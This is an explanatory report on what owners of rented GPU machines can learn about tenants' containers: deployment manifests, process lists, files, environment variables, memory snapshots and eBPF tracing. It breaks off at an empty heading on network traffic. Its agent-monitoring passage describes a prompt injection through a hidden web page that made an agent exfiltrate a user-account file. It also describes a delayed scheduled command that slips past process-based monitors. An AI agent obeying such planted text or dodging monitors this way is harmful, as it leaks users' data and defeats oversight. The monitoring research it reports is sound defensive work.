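# What independent GPU hosts can see of the containers they run for tenants

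## How a tenant's container comes to run on a stranger's machine

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the chips on which most artificial-intelligence software runs. Several online marketplaces, including Vast.ai, Akash and Lium, let people and small firms rent out their GPU machines. The host is the person or firm that owns and administers such a machine; Akash's documents use the word "provider". The tenant is whoever rents it, whether a person, a company, or a program that pays from a cryptocurrency wallet. Tenants mostly run their software in containers. A container is a group of processes (running programs) that the operating system separates from the machine's other processes. The host usually keeps the administrator account throughout the rental. What the host can learn about a tenant through that account depends on how the container reached the machine and what separates it from the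 rest of the system.

### A rental on Vast.ai

Vast.ai runs a marketplace for machines that their owners, called hosts, manage themselves. A host installs Ubuntu Linux, partitions the disks, installs NVIDIA's GPU drivers, opens network ports on the router and adds Vast.ai's hosting software. The host then lists the machine as an offer, with a price, an end date and a minimum number of GPUs per rental. The minimum limits how many tenants can share the machine, so a host with eight RTX 3090 cards and a minimum of two could have up to four tenants at once.

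When a tenant accepts the offer, a rental contract fixes the price, hardware and end date. The tenant chooses an image, which is a packaged file system with a start command, and adds settings such as open ports and environment variables (named values that programs read when they start). Vast.ai's guide *docker environment* explains that these choices become parameters of "docker create", the command that sets up a container in Docker, a widely used container program. If the tenant wants to log in through a remote terminal or a Jupyter notebook, Vast.ai also adds setup scripts to the container, and these scripts replace the image's own start command. The platform sets the resource limits. It assigns each GPU to one tenant at a time and allots processor time and memory in proportion to the GPUs rented, so a tenant with one of four GPUs can count on a quarter of the processor time. Tenants on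 one machine generally share its public internet address and receive different ports on it.

Hosts and tenants know very little about each other. Nanos, Nishball and Patel rented a machine for *Vast.ai*, a review for the ClusterMAX ratings of GPU clouds, and were given a container in Czechia. The marketplace showed them the country but not the owner's name, and an address lookup suggested two possible companies. Hosts have no established way to send a tenant a message. Tenants normally get a container, but *Linux Virtual Desktop*, another Vast.ai guide, describes a template that starts a virtual machine instead.

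### A rental on Akash

An Akash host has more to set up because Akash leases run on Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises containers across a group of machines (a cluster). Akash Network's *Kubernetes Cluster Setup* makes the host responsible for the cluster, though one machine is enough to form one. The instructions in Akash Network's *Kubernetes Cluster Setup with Kubespray* take 30 to 45 minutes and require root (Linux administrator) access, or the equivalent through the "sudo" command, on every machine.

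The host then installs Akash's provider software. Akash Network's *Provider Service Overview* divides it into services, of which one bids for work, one receives deployment descriptions and one manages the cluster. A rental goes through these steps:

1. The tenant posts an order on Akash's blockchain, a public ledger, with the processors, memory, storage and GPUs the job needs.
2. Each host's bidding service compares the order with the host's free capacity, reserves the resources, calculates a price and submits a bid. Most bids arrive within 30 to 120 seconds, according to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*.
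3. The tenant picks a bid and sends a transaction that creates a lease, which takes about six seconds to confirm.
4. The tenant sends the manifest, the deployment description that names the image and its settings, over an encrypted connection directly to the winning host. It does not go on the blockchain.
5. The host's software checks the manifest, matches it to the lease and has Kubernetes start the containers in a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes groups containers that belong together.

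The host owns the software that handled this, but no person on the host's side has to look at any of it. The tenant's service gets a web address under the host's domain, and the tenant gets its own logs by querying the host's system.

Each deployment runs in its own Kubernetes namespace, a named compartment within the cluster, and has resource limits. By default, it cannot include privileged containers, which have special powers over the machine. Akash Network lists network policies, the rules that restrict traffic between pods, as optional, so how well an Akash host separates its tenants on the network depends partly on how that host has configured the cluster.

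### The kernel, root and the container

On both routes, the tenant's processes end up running on someone else's Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file, obtain memory, send data over the network or gain access to a GPU, a program must make a request to the kernel, called a system call. The kernel checks the program's permissions, then performs the operation or returns an error. Many requests from an ordinary account fail that check, but the root account can read and change anything the kernel manages, and can also replace the kernel.

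A virtual machine includes a complete guest operating system, as Microsoft's *What is Docker?* explains, and so has its own kernel. Containers, by contrast, are isolated processes that share the operating system's kernel with other containers, according to Docker's *Use containers to Build, Share and Run your applications*. A tenant's Python program is thus another process on the host's kernel, alongside the host's own programs and those of any other tenants. Restrictions on what the process can see and use make it a container.

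Linux namespaces, which are different from Kubernetes namespaces, restrict what a container can see. According to the Linux manual page *namespaces(7)*, a namespace wraps a system-wide resource so that the processes inside appear to have their own copy. Linux has eight types, covering process numbers, network devices and ports, visible file systems, user accounts, hostnames, channels for messages between processes, clocks, and the control groups described next. A tenant who lists the running processes in a container with its own process namespace sees only that container's processes, numbered from 1.

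Control groups, or cgroups, organise a container's processes into groups whose resource use the kernel can limit and monitor (Linux man-pages, *cgroups(7)*, 2026). Vast.ai relies on them to give tenants proportional shares of a machine. According to Docker's security documentation, cgroups stop a container from exhausting the machine's resources but do not prevent it from accessing another container's data. Because the kernel has to measure what it limits, the host can also continuously see how much processor time and memory each container uses.

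The last restriction limits what root can do. A tenant is often root inside the container, but Linux splits root's powers into separate capabilities, and Docker withholds most of them by default. Root in the container may therefore be unable to mount file systems, load code into the kernel or create device files. Vast.ai gives its tenants unprivileged containers like this.

### Whom the isolation protects

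All of this protects tenants well from one another. Processes in one container cannot see those in another, or the host's system. But Docker lists incomplete isolation among the primary risks of containers, whether it comes from the default settings alone or in combination with kernel flaws. Still, a tenant needs some flaw to see out of a properly configured container, while the host can see into it without one.

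Process namespaces form a tree, with the machine's original namespace at the root. According to Linux man-pages' *pid_namespaces(7)*, a process is visible in its own namespace and every namespace above it, but can see only processes in its own namespace and the namespaces below it. The tenant's main program may be number 1 inside the container and number 48213 on the host's list. Host processes with the right privileges can enter the container's namespace, but a process in the container cannot enter the host's. The main program cannot intercept a kill signal sent by root on the host.

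Routine maintenance on Akash depends on this one-way view. Some tenants' programs fail to clean up after their finished subprocesses, which linger as "zombies" and take up slots in the kernel's process table. Akash Network gives hosts a script that runs as root every five minutes to deal with them. It searches the whole machine's process list, including tenants' processes, until it finds a zombie, then traces its parent processes to check whether it came from a container. If so, the script signals the parent process to clean up, then to terminate, and finally kills it. The script reads process records inside tenants' containers and can end a tenant's program, both without the tenant's cooperation, though its purpose is housekeeping and it inspects nothing of substance.

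The designers of these systems treated the host as a trusted party. Docker's background service normally runs as root, and Docker advises that only trusted users should control it, since anyone who does can start a container with access to the machine's entire file system. That advice makes sense for a company running its own programs on its own server, but on a rented machine, the stranger renting it out has that control. Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation* contrasts Kubernetes's similar trust in the host with confidential computing, which treats the infrastructure provider as a potential attacker. CNCF's *Confidential Containers Self-assessment* describes how confidential containers protect against the host by placing each pod in a hardware-encrypted virtual machine. Without that encryption, root on the host can read a container's memory and files. An ordinary virtual machine does little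 to change this, because the hypervisor, which runs virtual machines, sits on an operating system that the host controls.

### What the tenant may be running

Training produces a model. A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, often billions of them. A training program feeds a batch of examples through the model, measures the error in the output, calculates how each weight contributed to that error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A run may repeat the cycle with further batches many thousands of times, and it normally saves copies of the weights along the way so that a crash does not destroy the work.

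Inference is the use of a trained model without changing its weights. The model takes in text and produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, running a new calculation for each one. An inference server typically loads the weights once and then waits for requests, so its activity rises and falls with demand.

An agent loop is an ordinary, sometimes short, program that turns a language model's answers into actions. It sends the model a task and a description of the available tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model returns text that specifies the next step. The loop carries out that step, adds the result to the record and sends it all back to the model, repeating this until the task is finished or the run reaches a limit. The model only performs inference, while the loop accesses files, websites and accounts. The loop also leaves a lot behind. In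 the isolated environments that Docker offers for AI agents, Docker's *Architecture* lists installed packages and the agent's state and history among what persists until the user removes the environment.

An autonomous AI agent is an agent loop that runs for long periods with no person directing it. Its code may be identical to that of an assistant whose user reads every step, since whether somebody is directing it depends on what happens outside the container. Such an agent could in principle also be the tenant. A program that has a wallet's key can sign the command that creates a lease on Akash, and Vast.ai gives every container a key that software inside can use to stop or destroy its own rental.

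### Where the model and the loop run

An agent needs a loop and a model. These can run on separate machines, so a host may be running the loop, the model, or both.

In the self-contained layout, one container holds both the model and the agent. The model's weights, the agent's loop, its record of past steps and any passwords it uses are all on the host's hardware. Requests to the model never leave the machine, so the outside traffic consists mostly of the agent's actions.

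A tenant can also use the model-only layout, renting the GPU just for the model and keeping the agent's loop on a laptop or another server. The host's machine then runs an ordinary inference server, which could just as well be serving a customer-service chatbot. The machine still processes much of the agent's history, because the loop sends that history with its requests.

In the loop-only layout, the container runs the loop and reaches a model over the internet, usually one that an AI company operates and charges for by use. The host's machine holds the record and the passwords but not the model's weights. A tenant using this layout has little use for a GPU and good reason to avoid one, since Akash Network says GPU machines cost three to ten times as much as machines without GPUs. Some tenants combine layouts, for instance by running a loop that uses a small local model for simple steps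 and a remote one for hard steps.

### What a host can read, may read and could infer

A host can read whatever the kernel, the network and the GPU driver expose to root. Contracts, marketplace rules and law determine what it is allowed to read, and a host may be able to open a file that it has promised to leave alone. What it can infer depends on the evidence. For example, a host with root access can list the processes in a tenant's container, whether or not the hosting agreement allows it, and find one named "python". That name would fit a training run, a chatbot or an autonomous agent equally well.

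## What the host learns from the deployment description

A host starts learning about a container before creating it, because its software needs instructions on which image to run, how to start it and how much hardware to set aside. An Akash host gets the hardware request before it bids and the rest only after it wins the lease.

### What an Akash host knows before it bids

An Akash tenant describes both hardware and software in one file, written in the network's Stack Definition Language (SDL). Only part of this description goes on the blockchain. Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?* lists the fields of the public record: the tenant's account address, a sequence number, the deployment's state, the groups of resources it needs, and a hash of the manifest. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and the host can use it to check that the manifest it later receives is the one the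 tenant committed to. Nobody can read the manifest from its hash, but identical manifests have identical hashes, so a host could in principle hash the manifests of public templates and look for a match.

Akash Network's documentation is not entirely consistent about whether the deployment description tells hosts which container image they will run. *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes the deployment as a record on the blockchain that includes the containers to run. But the record's definition in *Application Layer* has no field for an image, and Akash's older operating instructions told hosts that they could not know the image until the tenant sent the manifest.

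Any host can read an order while it is open, which is about five minutes. The host's software checks whether the host has enough free capacity and meets any other requirements, such as a region or GPU model. Akash Network's *Bid Engine Service* explains that hosts can set prices with their own script, which receives the order's details. *Designing a Provider Price Script* (figurestudios, 2023), a guide for an Akash hackathon, lists what such a script can use: the tenant's address, the processor threads, memory and storage requested, the number of ports and dedicated internet addresses, and the number and model of GPUs.

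A host can infer the likely workload from a few kinds of request. A tenant who wants GPUs on several machines to exchange data at high speed has to ask for that capability in the order. Tenants usually need it to train a model across machines or to run one that is too large for a single machine. Most orders are less specific, since a request for one mid-range GPU would suit a chatbot, an image generator or a small training run.

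The wallet address is more useful for deciding whom to serve, because the host can look up the wallet's history on the public ledger. figurestudios suggests filtering tenants by their total funds, the date of their first transaction and their leases, and provides code that refuses any address on a blocklist. The guide's reasons for refusing a tenant include dummy leases that tie up a host's deposits and a reputation for hosting unwanted content. Hosts can also bid only for wallets on an approved list. Akash Network's *Reserved Instances* (2024) confirms that the provider software supports this, though the list applies to all of a host's machines at once. None of this identifies the tenant, who can open a new wallet, and a wallet controlled by a program may look no different from a person's.

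### What the manifest adds

Losing bidders never see the manifest. By default, the winning host closes the lease if the manifest doesn't arrive within five minutes, according to Akash Network's *Manifest Service*, so that a tenant who never sends one cannot keep hardware reserved. When the manifest arrives, the host's software checks its format, resources, price and requested web addresses, but not what the tenant's software does.

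Akash Network's SDL reference shows what tenants can put in the description:

- the image's name and version tag
- a start command and its arguments, which override those in the image
- environment variables
- the ports to open, whether the whole internet can reach them, and any domain names for the service
- the address, username and password of a private registry (an online store for images)
- the processors, memory, storage and GPUs, and the number of copies to run

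Some details in the deployment description can identify the tenant or unlock the tenant's other accounts. In Akash Network's *Stack Definition Language (SDL)*, the example environment variables include an API key, which works like a password for another online service. Akash's newer reference uses a database address as its example, and tenants often put a password in such an address. The host's cluster needs the registry login to download a private image, but the host could use the same login to download anything else it gives access to. Akash Network said in its original 2018 design that the manifest contained sensitive information that only participants in the deployment, including the host, should receive.

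A host needs no special skill to read a manifest. Akash Network's *Lease Management* gives hosts the commands for kubectl, the standard command-line tool for Kubernetes. The command `kubectl --namespace lease get manifests --show-labels` lists the manifests on the cluster, with labels that include each tenant's wallet address and deployment number. A similar command that includes a manifest's name prints that manifest in full. Akash Network presents these commands as a way to troubleshoot, for example to find a lease that has ended on the blockchain but still takes up resources on the cluster. The labels also let the host connect a wallet's public history with the software its owner is running.

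During a lease, a tenant can update the image tag, environment variables and start command in the description, but not the hardware, ports or number of copies. Each update puts a new hash on the blockchain and a new manifest on the host's machine. A host that read only the original description could be wrong about what is running now, although it could tell from the new hash that the description had changed.

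### The same information on a Docker machine

Vast.ai hosts do not receive an Akash manifest, but Docker stores much the same information about every container. A host with root access can run `docker inspect` to see the image name, start command, environment variables, ports and mounts (outside storage the container can use). The start command may reveal less than it would on Akash, since it may belong to Vast.ai's setup scripts, but `docker image inspect` still shows the image's original start command.

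Images also include a record of how they were built. An image consists of layers, each holding the file changes from one build step. `docker history` lists those steps, often with the commands used. A host might find a line that installs PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, or one that copies a file called "agent.py" into the image. Builders can merge layers or remove the history, but the files remain on the host's disk. An Akash host stores its tenants' images too, except in encrypted deployments, where the image is downloaded inside the encrypted virtual machine.

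### One description, line by line

Akash Network publishes an example deployment of Ollama, a program that downloads and runs language models. The example is for an encrypted GPU rental, but a tenant who removed the encryption setting would have an ordinary deployment. This is what a host could make of each part:

| Setting | What the host may conclude | What it may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Image `ollama/ollama:latest` | The tenant plans to run a language model, since Ollama is for inference | Which version of Ollama it is, because "latest" changes with new releases |
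| Port 11434, open to the internet | Programs elsewhere can send prompts to the model | Whether a person, a website or an agent loop sends them |
| Start command that launches Ollama and downloads `llama3.2:3b` | The first model is Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, which is small | That the tenant will use only this model |
| 4 processors, 16 GiB of memory and 20 GiB of storage | The job is modest, and the largest open models would not fit | How busy the service will be |
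| One NVIDIA GPU of any model | The tenant wants a GPU but does not need a particular one | How much of the GPU the job will use |
| No environment variables | The tenant has put no passwords or keys there | That no secrets will reach the container later |

The start command is the most informative line in the deployment description because it can name the model. The University of Arizona's instructions for Ollama describe an image file of about 2 GB and have users download a model separately, so the host could not identify the model from the image name. If the tenant removed the download from the start command and requested a model through the open port instead, the host would learn from the description only that the tenant was running Ollama.

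Duke University warns its researchers that the Ollama server has no login system for the programs that connect to it. Because the port is open, anyone who finds this deployment's address could send it prompts, so the host cannot assume that every prompt comes from the tenant.

The example sets a maximum price of 100,000 units of Akash's payment credit per block for a single GPU of any kind, or about 60 US dollars an hour at the rate in Akash's pricing guide. A host that saw this price might reasonably guess that the tenant had copied the example without editing it.

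The description contains nothing that would start an agent loop in the container, so the host can be fairly confident that none is running at launch. The host cannot rule out the model-only layout, in which a loop on another machine uses this model. Some Akash hosts also give tenants a command line inside the container, from which they could start a loop without sending a new manifest.

### What the description leaves out

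Many tenants' descriptions look alike because they start from the same templates. Akash Network's public library has more than 290 ready-made deployments, over 80 of them for AI on GPUs. Stock images can be even less informative than Ollama's. People use PyTorch both to train models and to run them, and a tenant may start a PyTorch container with a command that only keeps it running, then log in and do everything by hand. The host learns from that description only that the tenant probably plans some kind of machine learning.

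Tenants who build their own images tend to reveal more. In Akash Network's *Deploying OpenThinker-32B on Akash*, the tenant's image name is a Docker Hub username followed by "openthinker-32b", which gives the host an account to look up and a model name. Environment variables can also identify the model, as in the template in Akash Network's *H2O LLM Studio*, which has a variable called MODEL_NAME with the model filled in. But tenants choose these labels, so an image called "web-server" could contain a training program.

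The larger gap in the deployment description is that code and model weights often arrive after the container starts. For example, *ollama.sdl.yaml* (gosuri, 2023), an early Ollama deployment for Akash without encryption, launches the server, waits ten seconds and then downloads the Mistral model. Runpod, another GPU cloud, notes that a worker (a container that handles requests) without attached network storage downloads its model every time it starts cold. In both cases, leaving the weights out of the image is practical because they can be far larger than the software that runs them.

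A start command can fetch a program in the same way. If the command included the program's web address, the host would have that address, but the tenant could replace the file there at any time. To find out what the container downloaded, the host would have to examine the container's files or running processes.

### Closing leases by image name

Hosts have wanted to act on this information for years. Akash Network's older instructions included a section called "Close Leases Based on Image", with a script that ran every five minutes, searched the manifests for image names on the host's list and closed the matching leases. The sample entries on the list were PacketStream and Traffmonetizer, programs that pay people to let others use their internet connection. A host might well object to those because strangers' traffic would appear to come from its own IP address.

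That is good evidence that some hosts read manifests to decide what they will run, although it does not show how many used the script. Akash Network called the method suboptimal. The host's provider service had to restart after a closure because its transaction numbering no longer matched the blockchain's. The host also could not refuse an image in advance, so an unwanted program could run for several minutes before the next search.

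Matching names is also easy to evade, because a tenant can publish a copy of a blocked image under a new name with a single command. Akash Network provides such a command for a harmless purpose, changing the user account an image runs under.

Akash Network's *Content Moderation Working Group* first met in December 2022 to give hosts more control over the applications on their machines. In March 2023, the team behind Praetor, a management tool for hosts, requested about 50,000 US dollars from Akash's community fund. Akash Network's *Praetor (Provider Client) Funding* lists the team's proposed features, including bans on particular images and wallets. Murty (2024), in *Provider Content Moderation*, proposed a shared database of known offensive applications, which each host could adapt to its own policies. That proposal is still a draft, with an estimated completion date of December 31, 2026.

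Akash Network's *Operations* still lists blocking specific images among a host's tasks, but the lease management guide no longer includes a script for it. The guide explains how to close a single lease and warns against automating closures by running the old software inside the provider's pod, as the earlier script did. A host that wants automation now has to write its own, with exact allow or deny rules, a separate signing key with limited powers, and a record of every transaction.

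Akash Network requires hosts to give a reason code when they close a lease. The codes cover instability, planned decommissioning and a tenant's failure to send a manifest, but not unwanted software. A host that objects to an image would have to select "unspecified provider reason". Some leases also have a reclamation window, a notice period before the host can take its hardware back. The blockchain rejects any attempt to close such a lease early, even if the host has found that the tenant's image is on its blocklist.

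## What root access shows inside a running container

A host has to look inside a container to learn what has reached it since it started. According to *Pod Security*, the Lium marketplace's advice to its tenants, the owner of an ordinary machine can read the files, environment variables and process memory of a rented pod (a tenant's container), watch its unencrypted traffic, and modify or replace it. Lium calls this "a fundamental property of how Linux containers work" and tells tenants never to put wallet keys, API keys, database passwords or proprietary model weights on such a machine. The warning does not cover Lium's machines with hardware-encrypted memory.

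Vast.ai's blog post *Running Private AI Models Without the Risk of Data Exposure* (2025) describes each container as "separate from the host system and from other clients' containers", but acknowledges that sensitive data always runs some risk in a cloud. It does not mention that this separation restricts the container but not the host, whose root user can still read the container's data. For tenants with strict requirements, the post recommends Secure Cloud, a selection of vetted data centres with security certificates and signed data-processing agreements. These hosts are more accountable, but root on their machines can read just as much.

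### Processes and command lines

The kernel describes every running process in a directory called `/proc`, whose files it generates whenever a program reads them. These files include each process's name, full command line, parent process and open files. Root on the host can read them for every container on the machine. The command `ps auxf` lists all the processes as a tree, and `docker top` lists those in one container. Running either command takes a few seconds and no special skill.

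Kubernetes' *Forensic container analysis* (2023) uses a small demonstration container as its example. The host's process list included the command lines of the container's three processes, which showed a shell starting a Python program called counter.py and sending its output to a log file. Anyone reading the list could see where the log was without opening the container's files.

AI programs often have long command lines. An inference server's command line may include the model's name and the port, and a training program's may include the dataset, the batch size and the folder for saved weights. An agent's tools, such as a browser or a compiler, appear as child processes. Many of these run for less than a second, so a host that checks the process list once a minute will miss most of them. Programs can also change the name and command line they display.

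### Files and logs

An image's layers are read-only. When a container starts, Docker or Kubernetes adds a writable layer on top to hold every file the container creates or changes. This layer is normally an ordinary directory on the host. `docker diff` lists the files that differ from the image, and root can open, copy or search them with standard tools. Storage that the tenant has attached separately is not in the writable layer, but root can reach it through a link in `/proc` that leads to the file system as a container process sees it.

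In an AI tenant's container, the host might find downloaded weights with a configuration file that describes the model, a training dataset, or an agent's source code and notes. Looking through one tenant's files is easy, though it may take a while if they fill hundreds of gigabytes. Tenants can encrypt files, but a program that uses them must hold the key in memory.

Docker also saves whatever the container's main program prints, and `docker logs` displays it. `kubectl logs` does the same on an Akash cluster. Training programs commonly print the current step and the training loss, while some agents print each action and its result. Other programs write their own log files, which end up in the writable layer. In the Kubernetes example, the log listed every web request to the container, including one that sent a secret key to be stored in memory. The key was part of the web address, so it appeared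 in the log too.

Whether prompts reach the disk depends on the software. For *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama put random markers in prompts to two programs that run language models locally, then later searched the programs' files for them. With the default settings they tested, LM Studio wrote the prompts to a plain-text log, where they remained for days. New prompts stopped appearing there after the researchers switched off one logging option. They found no markers in Ollama's files, so the host of an Ollama container might have to look for prompts in memory.

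### Environment variables

A host can read the environment variables in the deployment description from the manifest or with `docker inspect`. In `/proc`, root can also read the variables that each process received when it started. If a tenant logs in, sets an API key as an environment variable in the shell and then launches an agent, the key is not in the deployment description, but root can read it from the agent's `/proc` entry with a single command. Changes that a program makes to its variables after it starts don't show up there.

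Some programs fetch their passwords from an online vault instead of reading them from environment variables. Lium recommends this to tenants who must use an ordinary machine. It also recommends that they use short-lived credentials with few permissions and replace them after the rental. The host can still read the credentials, because the program has to hold them in memory, but these measures limit how long the host could use them and for what.

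### Process memory

A program can keep its data encrypted on disk and on the network, but it normally has to decrypt the data in memory to use it. Root can read a process's memory through `/proc` or with a debugger. *Arca* (2026), a design for confidential containers, assumes in its threat model that an attacker with root on the host can inspect or modify the memory of any container.

Kubernetes can also copy a whole running container. *KEP-2008*, the design document for this feature, presents it as a way to investigate a suspicious container without alerting an intruder inside. Normally only the machine's administrators can use it, which on a rented machine means the host. According to CRIU, whose software makes the copy, Kubernetes has enabled the feature by default since version 1.30. The feature works only if the software that runs the containers supports it.

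In the Kubernetes example, one command produced an 8.6 MiB archive of the container's memory, processes and changed files. Searching the memory pages with `grep`, a standard text-search tool, then revealed the secret key. A rented AI container could easily use 64 GiB of memory, more than 7,000 times as much, and copying takes more time and disk space as memory use grows. Kubernetes times out after two minutes by default, so a host copying a large container might have to raise that limit.

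Ibrahim and his co-authors found 13 or 14 readable copies of a prompt in a model server's memory after it had answered. The server copies the text repeatedly as it unpacks the request and inserts the prompt into the model's template. When it no longer needs a copy, it marks the memory as free but does not erase the contents. After twelve users had sent prompts one after another, the researchers could still recover text from eleven of them. A modified server that erased some of its data left 78 copies instead of 110, but text from the same number of users remained.

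Moving part of the model to a GPU didn't solve the problem, because the CPU still handled the text. After the server shut down, the researchers found no markers in the memory they examined. They assumed the attacker was an ordinary program running under the same user account as the server, and root on a host has at least that much access. But they tested four fairly small models with consumer software, so the number of copies may differ on the servers that tenants typically run.

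### GPU processes and GPU memory

NVIDIA's `nvidia-smi` command lists the processes on each GPU, with their process numbers, names and memory use. It also reports how busy the GPU is and how much power it draws. The host can look up a process number in `/proc` to find which container the process belongs to.

Reading GPU memory takes more work than reading ordinary memory because Linux doesn't expose it through a simple file. One way is to use cuda-checkpoint, a tool that suspends a program's use of the GPU. According to NVIDIA, the tool waits for current work to finish, copies the GPU's memory into the machine's main memory and releases the GPU. If an 80 GB GPU's memory is nearly full, the host needs almost 80 GB of free main memory.

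In *CRIUgpu*, Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues (2025) combined this tool with CRIU to save a container's ordinary memory and GPU memory in a single snapshot, without changing the tenant's program. They tested the system on training runs for language models, including one with 8 billion weights, and on several kinds of NVIDIA GPU. They wanted to let long jobs resume after a failure, but a host could search the same snapshot. The Kubernetes design document still warns that the copying feature fails for containers with GPUs other than AMD's, although CRIU has supported NVIDIA GPUs since version 4.0.

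The host would find mostly numbers in the memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that PyTorch and vLLM, a common inference server, place a model's weights in large, continuous blocks in a predictable order. Someone with only a raw copy of the memory can use that order to reconstruct the model. CloakLM scatters and shuffles the blocks, but the paper acknowledges that no such software defence works against an attacker who controls the host's operating system, because that attacker can look up where everything is.

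A host that wanted a model's weights would usually find it easier to copy the file from the container's disk than to read them from GPU memory. GPU memory is more useful when the tenant encrypts that file, or when a training run has changed the weights since it last saved them. GPU memory also contains intermediate values the model has computed from the current conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues cite attacks that reconstructed prompts from such data, but searching main memory for the text itself is simpler.

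### Tracing system calls with eBPF

All of these methods show a container at one moment. To record events as they happen, a host can use eBPF, a Linux feature that lets root load small programs into the running kernel. Each program runs whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process starting or a file opening. Before a program can run, the kernel checks it and rejects it if it might run forever or access memory it shouldn't. Since containers share the host's kernel, eBPF programs on the host can monitor all the tenants on the machine or just one container.

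eBPF can also watch functions inside ordinary programs, including those that encrypt and decrypt web traffic. A host that records the text just before encryption and just after decryption can read an agent's conversation with a remote model without breaking the encryption.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, used this method to monitor AI agents from the outside. AgentSight records the agent's prompts, the model's replies, the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. It then links each reply to the actions that follow, using three clues:

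- The action came from the agent's process or one of its descendants.
- It happened within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply.
- It involved a file name, web address or command that appeared in the reply.

A second language model reads the linked record and explains what the agent seems to have been doing.

The researchers measured the slowdown with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on three tasks. It took 3.4% longer to study a code repository, 4.9% longer to write code and 0.4% longer to compile a project, an average of 2.9%. They also describe three trials. In one, a web page with hidden instructions tricked an agent into sending out a file listing the machine's user accounts. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model identified the attack. In another, it detected that an agent was repeating a failed web search. The last trial followed six agents working on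 the same code and produced 3,153 merged events, which showed the agents delaying each other with locked files. Zheng and colleagues give no error rates.

AgentSight follows only the agent's process and its descendants. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that it would miss a harmful command that an agent schedules for an hour later, because the system's scheduler would run the command after the agent had exited. AgentLoupe labels the files an agent writes to connect later actions to the original prompt. It slowed Claude Code by 4.5% to 8%, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on the same machine. It worked in two test cases, but Bao and colleagues have not measured how often its links are wrong. A marketplace host needs such labels less, because it can trace everything in a tenant's container, including scheduled jobs.

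*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower tool that records which process read or wrote which file. It does not capture prompts, and it slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. *gpu_ext* (2025) extends eBPF to the GPU. Its tools measure when pieces of GPU work start and finish, with an overhead of 3% to 14%, compared with 85% or more for the same kind of measurement using NVBit, an older NVIDIA tool.

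These agent tracers are designed for people who monitor agents on their own machines and know which process to follow. A host would have to identify that process for each tenant and find the encryption functions, which may be in a library inside the tenant's image or built into the agent program itself. In the self-contained layout, the loop may exchange data with its model without encryption. AgentSight's encryption probes would capture nothing in that case, and the host would have to record the data passing through the container's network calls.

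### Virtual machines and sandboxes without memory encryption

Some hosts add another layer between the tenant and the host's kernel. gVisor is a sandbox that handles most of a container's system calls in a program of its own, so the host's kernel sees gVisor's requests instead of the tenant's. Kata Containers runs each container or pod in a small virtual machine with a separate kernel. Akash Network's *Confidential Computing*, a draft proposal from 2025, recommends Kata over full virtual machines because tenants can keep using ordinary container images and hosts can keep using Kubernetes. In that proposal, protection from the host comes from the memory encryption that Akash wants to combine with Kata. Without encryption, a host can still see a good deal:

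| Source | gVisor | Kata | Ordinary virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes | Missing from the host's usual list, but gVisor's own tools show them | Missing from the host's list, but the host can run a command inside the container | The host sees one process for the entire virtual machine |
| Files | The image is readable; changed files may be harder to separate out | Usually readable, because the host shares the files with the virtual machine | On a virtual disk, which the host can copy and open unless the tenant encrypts it |
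| Printed output | Readable | Readable | Only what reaches the virtual machine's console |
| System calls | Mostly hidden from the host's eBPF programs, though gVisor can report them | Hidden from the host's eBPF programs | Hidden from the host's eBPF programs |
| Memory | Readable | Readable, but as one large block | Readable, but as one large block |

Of the three, an ordinary virtual machine hides the most from the host. If the host gives the virtual machine a whole GPU, the host's NVIDIA driver no longer manages the card, and `nvidia-smi` on the host cannot list the tenant's GPU processes.

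A host can reconstruct much of what happens inside a virtual machine by reading its memory from outside and working out which parts hold its processes and files, a practice called virtual machine introspection. *A High-performance Real-time Container File Monitoring Approach Based on Virtual Machine Introspection* (2025) describes a system that monitors the files of containers inside a virtual machine as programs access them. The system is meant to detect intruders, but it needs only the kind of access that a host already has. The obstacle for a small host is expertise, since introspection software has to interpret the guest kernel's data, while reading the files of a container that runs directly on the host takes one familiar command.

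### From access to understanding

Prompts, agent instructions and the results of an agent's actions may all be in readable text on the host's machine. Finding them is harder than it was in the experiments, where the Kubernetes author searched for a key he had put there himself and Ibrahim and colleagues searched for their own markers. A host usually doesn't know what a tenant has typed, but it could look for typical patterns, such as the beginning of a well-known company's API keys or the field names that chat programs put around each message. That would find some conversations, mixed with fragments of web pages, program code and old copies of the same text.

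A talk on Kubernetes snapshots at FOSDEM, an open-source developers' conference, separates taking a snapshot from parsing it and interpreting the program's state. Kubernetes provides a command for taking the snapshot. To parse and interpret it, the host needs software written for that program's data layout, or a person with time to read the data. Logs are the easiest source to understand because programmers write them for people to read.

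A host could use a language model, as AgentSight and AgentLoupe both do, to summarize a tenant's logs or traces. But the host would have to set up the collection for each tenant's software, pay for the model and check its answers. A host with dozens of tenants probably has no such system, and is more likely to inspect one container after a complaint or a technical fault than to inspect them all.

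The text may also not answer the important question of whether anyone was directing the model. A host might find instructions telling a model to research a company and write a report, followed by a hundred web searches, but that would show only that an agent loop was running in the container.

### Whether the tenant would notice

Most inspection leaves few signs inside the container. When root reads `/proc` or copies a file from the host's side, no new process appears in the tenant's process list. Reading a file can update its last-access time, but the host can turn that off. Opening a command line inside the container with `docker exec` is easier to catch, because the tenant can see the extra process while it runs.

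Copying a container's memory may pause it. The small container in the Kubernetes example froze for about 0.12 seconds, and its programs received no notice. A snapshot that includes the GPU is more disruptive. CRIUgpu blocks new GPU work during the copy and, by default, waits up to ten seconds for current work to finish. A tenant who times every training step could spot the pause, but a busy disk or a slow network can cause pauses too. eBPF tracing doesn't cause a single distinct pause, and Bao and colleagues note that on long agent tasks, ordinary variation in network delays and in the number of model calls outweighs the tracing overhead.

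Tenants can leave a fake password or API key in the container and set up an alert for any attempt to use it. The alert would expose a host that tries the credential, but not one that only reads it.

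## What network traffic gives away

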